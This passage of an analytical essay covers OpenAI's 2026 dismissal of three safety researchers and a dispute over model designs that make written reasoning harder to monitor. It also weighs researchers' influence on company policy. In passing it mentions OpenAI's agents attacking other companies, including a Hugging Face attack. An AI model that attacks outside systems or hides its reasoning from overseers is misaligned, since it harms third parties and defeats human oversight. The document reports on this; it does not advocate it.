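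The strongest argument for the statement's influence is that it made later action easier. Jasmine Wang, one of the three former OpenAI employees, had coined the term "pacing", and by September Amodei and Altman were both using it. But Altman attributed his change of mind to the Hugging Face attack. On the day of Gold's report, he said AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels". The statement gave executives a less alarming word than "pause" for slowing down, but it is harder to argue that it also gave them their reasons.

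If governments built a system for pacing AI, it could limit leaders, because an outside body might stop a training run that an executive had ordered. It would not cover what the executive did with a model he already had. Schulman wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. That would be faster, but the companies that designed the rules could also drop them.

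### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

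The dispute grew out of an argument about how to keep models' written reasoning open to inspection. Over the summer, some researchers feared that companies would adopt designs that reason longer but write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a plan for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar plan in August. Balesni said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

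On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", and OpenAI began looking for a leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted app. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny ever sharing any outside the company.

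| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked for her access to be removed, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

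All three say they received nothing in writing. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was becoming harder to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had punished them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, as quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. He later sounded less certain, saying part of him wished it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and a lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

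OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving honest mistakes. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself.

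Neither account is complete. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages prevent a company from confirming that an employee kept its secrets. But the company has not publicly described what any of the three disclosed, and the spokeswoman's remark about Wang is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she heard. Both sides could be partly right, since managers who sincerely suspected a leak may have suspected these people first because they talked to outsiders so much. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

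The three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next, nobody left at the company could know what was allowed. They closed with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan staff had used in 2023 to demand Altman's return.

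They had good reason to address the letter to the committee, which can delay a release and does not answer to Altman. But OpenAI's research leaders gave the public answer, and the committee is not known to have replied. In the public statement, OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company also responded with an internal memo.

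OpenAI included METR in the assessments it agreed to in November, so the former employees' worst fear for METR did not come true. OpenAI's research leaders accepted that preserving monitoring required "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", wording that leaves the company free to wait for its rivals. They said less about the request for clear rules, answering mainly that many researchers already work productively with outside groups.

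With access to both the messages and the leaked material, the committee could settle much of the dispute without publishing secrets. It could ask an outside lawyer to examine what each researcher shared, whether managers had approved it, and whether OpenAI had treated other employees the same way. If managers had used a leak inquiry to remove critics, the committee would have reason to doubt the information they give it. Evidence of a serious breach would give staff more reason to trust OpenAI's account.

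The dismissals matter for bargaining whichever account is true. OpenAI was willing to lose three safety researchers while senators, reporters and its own staff were watching how it treated safety. The company either decided that losing them would do it less harm than keeping them, or did not make that comparison at all. Employees who had thought they could safely disagree in the open also learned that the limits were less clear than they had supposed. Wang urged them to take a stand, but a frightened employee is more likely to stay quiet or look for another job.

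### Did researchers reshape OpenAI's policy?

The day after the dismissals, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other companies, where they were shaping policy, challenging executives and complicating talks with Washington. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Besides the Illinois bill, she cited OpenAI's late support for a California bill on independent audits. She also reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

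An OpenAI spokesperson gave her a different explanation, saying that the company had plenty of internal debate but that its policy positions were ultimately driven by "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it was improving. This is plausible for the autumn, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies, but it fits the spring much less well. OpenAI's technology can't have changed enough in a few weeks to explain why the company supported a liability shield in Illinois and then a much stronger bill there. Staff had complained in between, which makes their account more credible.

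OpenAI faced other pressures that spring. The liability bill was also controversial outside the company. New York and California already had laws on frontier AI, so OpenAI had less to lose by accepting similar rules elsewhere. Lehane presented the three states' laws as a model for a federal law, which could spare OpenAI from having different duties in every state. Curi's sources close to the companies said executives now saw some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence its content. An executive with that aim might have switched bills even if researchers had not objected, although their objections may have made him do it sooner.

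A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer leading on policy. This complaint is better evidence of the researchers' influence than their own accounts, because the source wanted OpenAI to oppose regulation and had no reason to flatter its staff. But blaming the researchers was also a convenient way to explain why an ally had become less useful, and a White House official contradicted the source by calling OpenAI an incredible partner.

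An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives of AI companies must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain their best researchers. If investors believe this, it could matter a great deal, because they lose no personal power when a company limits its leaders and so have more reason than the chief executive to accept such limits. The remark contrasts with OpenAI's argument to a court during its restructuring that its unusual structure made it harder to attract and keep skilled staff. Both statements could be true, because researchers may want a cautious employer that also pays in ordinary shares.

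But one unnamed investor's opinion is weak evidence for the whole industry, and it concerns safety and regulation rather than limits on leaders. A company could follow the advice fully by testing its models carefully and endorsing a few state bills, and so keep its researchers without reducing its chief executive's powers.

The White House accord of 29 September is another competing explanation for what OpenAI did that autumn. Brockman and five other technology executives signed it with President Trump. The executives agreed to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in wording quoted by Reuters. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Both could limit a company's leaders, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It came too late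 to explain the Illinois bill or the statement of 1 June. It could explain part of OpenAI's approach to outside assessors, and perhaps the timing of Brockman's withdrawal from the super PAC.

Curi thought that any deal the companies made with the government or one another would also have to satisfy their top scientists. That would give the scientists a veto, like the researchers Belfield describes who refuse to build weapons. The military contracts don't fit this claim well, because OpenAI and Google both signed them even though hundreds of employees were opposed. Staff had more success on Illinois and the super PAC, but OpenAI's leaders had little revenue at stake there.

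News of Brockman's withdrawal and of the dismissals came within two days of each other. Dislike of the donations had spread well beyond the safety teams, and an executive could end the complaints by no longer donating his own money. The three dismissed researchers wanted OpenAI to show outsiders more of its work and to forgo some model designs. With either change, the company might have lost an advantage over its rivals.
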